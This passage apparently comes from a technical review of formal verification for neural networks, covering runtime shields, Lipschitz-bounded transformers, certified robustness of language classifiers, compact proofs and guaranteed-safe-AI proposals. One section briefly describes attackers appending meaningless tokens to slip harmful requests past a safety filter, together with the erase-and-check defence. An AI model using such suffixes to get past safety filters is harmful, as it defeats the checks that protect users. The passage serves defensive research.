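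Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, replace this test with an exact one. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, and they check only the regions that contain part of the boundary h = 0. The system stays inside if and only if h, calculated with the slope of each of these regions, never decreases along the system's motion at the boundary. In the example, both regions have a slope of 1, so the certificate passes. Their algorithm uses IBP to find one region on the boundary, then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered the whole boundary. Because the condition is exact, a violation proves that the certificate is wrong, which earlier methods for ReLU certificates could not do.

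### Guarding an unverified policy

A developer can also leave the main policy unverified and guard it at run time. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a small trusted controller backs up a more capable one. A monitor checks each action the more capable controller proposes and switches to the trusted controller when necessary. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually call such a filter a shield.

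Suppose a proof shows that the trusted controller keeps the system inside a region R from every state in R. Before each action, the monitor computes a box that contains every possible next state, allowing for sensor errors and disturbances. If the whole box lies inside R, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the trusted controller acts. Either way, the system stays in R, whatever the main policy does. The monitor receives the proposed action as a number and only has to bound one step of the physics. The main policy can therefore have any architecture or size, and its actions can vary with the state as sharply as the developer likes.

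Loose bounds now reduce performance without invalidating the guarantee. Suppose R is the interval [−1, 1] and an action would take the state to somewhere between 0.93 and 0.97. If the monitor's interval is three times as wide, it runs from 0.89 to 1.01, which extends outside R, so the monitor blocks a safe action. The size of R matters more, because a drone restricted to a small certified region cannot use most of what its main policy can do, however precise the monitor is.

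A monitor that looks several steps ahead has to bound the main policy. Chaudhury and colleagues give this as a reason to train policies to have tight bounds, since a fast verifier could then recheck the policies when obstacles or goals change during operation. Their experiments do not include such a monitor.

The guarantee holds only if the physics model and the assumed error limits are correct and the trusted controller takes over in time. It also does not ensure that the system completes its task. A guard that makes a vehicle brake in front of an obstacle prevents a collision, but if the main policy keeps steering straight ahead, the vehicle never gets past.

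## Studies of transformers and language models

Most of the networks covered so far classify small images or control simple machines. Language models use a different architecture, the transformer. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector called its embedding. Some layers process each token separately, much like the networks in earlier sections. The others use attention, which moves information between tokens.

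An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. To update a token, the head multiplies that token's query, entry by entry, with the key of every token, and adds up the products to get one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Queries and keys both depend on the input, so computing a score means multiplying input-dependent quantities together, whereas an ordinary ReLU network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights.

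### Attention and the Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Suppose each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and the tokens are 0, s and −s. The first token gives every token a score of 0, so its output is the plain average, which is 0. If it moves slightly above zero, its score for s rises, its score for −s falls, and its output shifts towards s. The rate of this shift is

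(1 + 2s²)/3,

which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. The first token's sensitivity depends on how far apart the other tokens are, and nothing limits that distance.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded range of inputs. But according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds on this constant grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the text.

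Kim and colleagues proposed a replacement, L2 attention, which scores each pair of tokens by minus the squared distance between query and key. In the example, a token at 0 then gives almost no weight to tokens at 10 and −10, and the rate falls from 67 to about 1. L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs, provided that queries and keys use the same weight matrix. Each token's query then equals its own key, so a head can never give another token more weight than the token it is updating, whereas standard attention can.

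The bound on the Lipschitz constant of L2 attention grows with the length of the text. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens roughly doubles the bound in the ℓ∞ norm and multiplies it by about 18 in the ℓ2 norm. Numerical evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests that the true constant grows with length too.

Brau and colleagues describe a more thorough redesign called LipsFormer, which also replaces layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides a token's entries by their standard deviation, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the entries become equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider these designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification. LipNeXt, the largest certified image model described earlier, does not use attention.

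### Training a transformer under a Lipschitz limit

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how well transformers predict text when a Lipschitz bound holds throughout training. They divided attention scores by the query length d instead of the usual √d, which limits attention's sensitivity as long as the embeddings stay small. They also removed layer normalisation and changed the residual connections. In a model with N layers, each block computes

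((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x)

instead of x + block(x). If every block is 1-Lipschitz, so is this combination, whereas an ordinary residual connection could double the bound at every layer. Finally, they capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters that predict the next token of internet text.

| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
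|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| No cap, ordinary architecture | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a cap of 16 needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. Its Lipschitz bound is useless for certification. If the top token's score were 10 higher than the runner-up's, the certified radius would be around 10⁻²⁶³, far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, which is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

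The true Lipschitz constant is probably much smaller than 10²⁶⁴. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the largest activation over 393,000 tokens was 160, far below what the worst case allows. This evidence is indirect, because the size of activations on ordinary text does not measure how quickly they change with the input.

The drop to 21.2% measures how much accuracy is lost when every layer is limited and the model is trained with the usual loss. It does not show that slowly changing functions predict text badly. As with image classifiers, dividing the most accurate capped model's scores by 10²⁶³ would lower its bound to 10 without changing its accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues chose not to rescale the scores because they wanted a small bound at every layer. In the experiments on images, the usual loss had already worked poorly under a small Lipschitz limit.

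Limiting the Lipschitz bound hurt performance little on an easier task, predicting Shakespeare's text. A model with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than that of a larger public baseline, though the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

### Verifying trained transformers

A verifier can also bound an ordinary transformer's behaviour near one particular text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the first method for this in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They studied classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. Their main specification requires the label to stay the same whenever the embedding of one word moves by up to ε.

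Backward linear bounds have been extended to attention by enclosing each product xy between two planes. If x and y both range over [−1, 1], the lower plane is −x − y − 1. It equals the product wherever x or y is −1, but it falls to −3 at x = y = 1, where the product is 1. An attention layer contains many such products.

The table gives average ℓ2 radii for ten Yelp reviews of at most 32 words. The last column is the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that would change the model's prediction. No valid certified radius can exceed this distance.

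| Layers | Certified by IBP | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Going from one layer to three cuts the radius certified by linear bounds by 85%, while the distance to the nearest word that changes the model's verdict stays almost the same. This suggests that the radius shrinks because the bounds get looser rather than because the models become more fragile. However, the verifier also has to cover vectors that lie between words, and some of these vectors might change the verdict at a shorter distance than any real word.

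Shi and colleagues also changed the architecture for verification, removing the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation because it loosened the bounds. Accuracy remained comparable. They did not attempt large pre-trained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to bound tightly.

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) adapted zonotopes to attention and certified radii on average 28 times larger than those of earlier work. *GaLileo* bounds the softmax as a single function of all its scores, which gave radii up to 3.24 times those of Shi and colleagues in a similar running time.

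Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) improved the planes in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. In the example above, x + y − 1 is another valid lower plane, and it is tight where x or y is 1. Any weighted average of the two planes is also valid, and their equal average is the constant −1, which is the product's true minimum. Their method finds good weights with gradient-based optimisation, much as α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its ReLU bounds.

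They tested it on 1,400 problems, using models with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The certified radius was up to 3.6 times as large as the one Shi and colleagues' method certified with six layers, and up to 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. Each problem still involved a single perturbed word and a positive or negative classification.

In larger models, researchers have bounded individual components. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) separately certifies each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The main difficulty is the product of query and key. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens if the query can vary, but takes polynomial time for common input regions, such as boxes, if the query is fixed.

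Ataei's method tracks how the tokens a head attends to relate to the values it reads from them. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, while the range of the head's output shrinks in proportion to the radius. Halving the radius therefore halves the error relative to that range. With interval bounds, the relative error stays about the same however small the radius. On every head, Ataei's bounds were tighter than linear bounds, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. They bound one head's contribution but do not establish which token the whole model will predict.

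Combining bounds across layers can quickly make them too loose to be useful. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a generalised zonotope method on a four-layer synthetic transformer. At a radius of 0.005, the method certified only 12.5% of the queries tested at layer 2 and none at layer 3. An alternative method, which approximates all the earlier layers together with one linear function, avoided this drop. But it estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled inputs, which may miss the largest error, so its result is not a proof.

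### Certificates for edits to text

Some specifications list the allowed edits directly, because a ball around an embedding does not correspond to any natural set of edits. Bonaert and colleagues certified classifiers on long texts in which an attacker can replace every word with any of its synonyms. A text with 20 words and five options for each has about 95 trillion versions. The researchers estimate that checking every version would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as their method.

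Inserting or deleting a word is harder to handle because it changes the position of every later word. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents ARC-Tran, a verifier that tracks these positions and covers edits that change a text's length. The verifier applies to decoder-only transformers, the type used for most language models.

Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz approach by Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025). It measures the distance between two texts by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and bounds how much each layer can magnify that distance. A single run of the model then gives a number of edits within which its classification is certified not to change. The method is applied to convolutional text classifiers, so it does not solve the problem with attention.

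Randomized smoothing can certify transformers without bounding attention. In 2020, Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu repeatedly replaced words in a text with random synonyms, ran a classifier such as BERT on each version, and took the most common prediction. As with images, the guarantee is statistical, and each version requires another run of the model.

In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues described a related method, erase-and-check, for protecting a filter for harmful requests. Some attackers try to get a harmful request past the filter by appending apparently meaningless tokens. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full request and on every version with up to d tokens removed from the end, and blocks the request if the filter flags any of them. If the filter recognises the original request as harmful, appending up to d tokens cannot hide it, because one of the shortened versions is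 the original.

This proof works for a filter of any architecture. The method requires running the filter d + 1 times per request and causes more false alarms, since shortening a harmless request can make it look harmful. It also does not protect against a reworded request that the filter does not detect.

### Proofs based on how a model works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs, without a perturbation radius. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head and no other layers of neurons. The models' average accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs was 99.92%.

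The researchers first worked out how the models solve the task. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers it attends to. They then wrote proofs in two parts. The first part is a general theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates a model's accuracy, and the second is that calculation for a particular model. The second part accounts for nearly all of a proof's length, which they measure in arithmetic operations.

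| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group and bound parts of the model separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without correcting for shared variables | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking only inputs with at most three different numbers takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input, and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shorter proofs save work by bounding parts of the model separately, but they lower the proved accuracy far more because a number that affects two parts can then take a different value in each. The same error occurs when IBP bounds x + (−x). Moving most of the shared number's effect into one of the two parts before bounding them doubled the proved accuracy.

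Gross and colleagues estimated how much of each model a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters that remain if the proof's assumptions hold. Shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. Some proofs assume that attention scores follow one simple pattern. At the same length, these proofs gave higher bounds for models that followed the pattern more closely.

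The main obstacle was the buildup of small errors with no known structure. Attention scores come from a product of several matrices, which one simple pattern approximates well. But when a proof approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the estimated total error was orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound became trivial. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up across layers. If they are right, this kind of proof will be harder to apply to deeper models.

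*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of whether an explanation of a model is accurate and simple. It also cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) on networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract multiplication. These networks are again small models with a precise mathematical task.

AI systems can now write very long machine-checked proofs, but this speeds up only part of certifying a model. They could prove the general theorem or the correctness of a certifier's code, and researchers have already produced machine-checked proofs of both kinds. The calculation on a particular model's weights still has to run, and it can be short only if the model has structure that the proof can use. AI could help more by finding that structure, which Gross and colleagues did by hand.

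### Would required certificates favour weaker models?

An argument that they would has four steps:

1. A regulator or customer requires a proof about a model before its developer can release it.
2. Only networks with tight bounds can get such a proof.
3. Networks with tight bounds are less capable than other networks that cost the same to build.
4. Developers who want approval will therefore build less capable networks.

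Scaling is the usual reply to the claim that tight bounds reduce capability, but it would refute the claim only if certified networks caught up with uncertified networks that use the same compute. Certified image models have improved as they have grown, and approximation theorems show that accurate networks with tight bounds exist for many tasks, but uncertified networks also improve with size. There is little evidence about language models. In experiments by Newhouse and colleagues, no model trained on internet text had both a small Lipschitz bound and competitive accuracy. This is a failure of current methods on one architecture, and no theorem shows that it is unavoidable.

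Smoothing can certify networks that lack tight bounds, at least if the regulator accepts a small chance of error. But it needs a small set of possible answers to vote on. A language model rarely writes the same paragraph twice, so a vote over whole texts has no clear winner. Smoothing can still certify yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a request is harmful.

Developers can also certify a checker for a model's output instead of proving anything about the model, an approach also used in runtime guards for controllers. For example, a language model can write a program together with a formal proof that the program meets its specification, and a small, trusted proof checker accepts the program only if the proof is valid. The guarantee does not depend on how the model works, and a more capable model will find valid proofs more often. For tasks like this, requiring certificates favours more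 capable models, the opposite of what the argument predicts. But the approach requires a precise statement of what the output must do, which exists for many programs and mathematical problems but not for medical advice or a negotiation.

Compact proofs are another way to avoid the requirement for tight bounds, because they use whatever structure a model has. A regulator who accepted them would favour models that people or AI systems can explain in detail. This could again put capable models at a disadvantage if many of their components have no short explanation. The experiments on one-layer transformers are too small to show whether it would.

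The argument is most convincing when the requirement is a fast, deterministic proof of how a whole network responds to small changes in its input. A regulator would first have to decide whether that is the right requirement.

### What to prove about a general agent

For an AI agent that follows written instructions, a ball around an input rarely describes what its users want. Changing one letter of "do not delete the files" gives "do now delete the files", and the agent should then act differently. A certificate that its behaviour stays the same after any single edit would guarantee a mistake on one of these instructions. A small ball would also leave out the same request expressed in entirely different words. In addition, an agent acts many times, and whether an action is harmful can depend on what other people and programs do next.

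*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining safety by an agent's effects. The approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the agent meets the specification according to the world model. Gross and colleagues cite this proposal as one motivation for their search for compact proofs.

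The Lyapunov proofs for controllers follow this plan on a small scale, with equations of motion as the world model and convergence to a target as the specification. They cover at most eight state variables, whereas a world model for a general agent would have to include people, software and organisations. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple. One of its aims was to build a "gatekeeper" that uses world models and proofs to limit the risks from other AI systems.

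Andrew Dickson criticised this line of research in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that a proof applies to a model of the world, and that nobody can model biology or human behaviour precisely enough for the proof to guarantee much about the real world. The necessary measurements of the world's current state are also unavailable. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to keep inspecting the physical machines to confirm that they match the proof's assumptions. Progress in AI theorem proving does not resolve these objections, because they concern the model and the data.

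Supporters can reply that a world model need not be precise, because if it gives a range for each uncertain quantity, the verifier can prove safety for every value in the range. Such a world model is itself an over-approximation. The proof may not hold in reality if the ranges are too narrow, and the verifier will reject safe actions if they are too wide. For instance, if the model allows people to react to an email in almost any way, the verifier could never certify that sending one is harmless.
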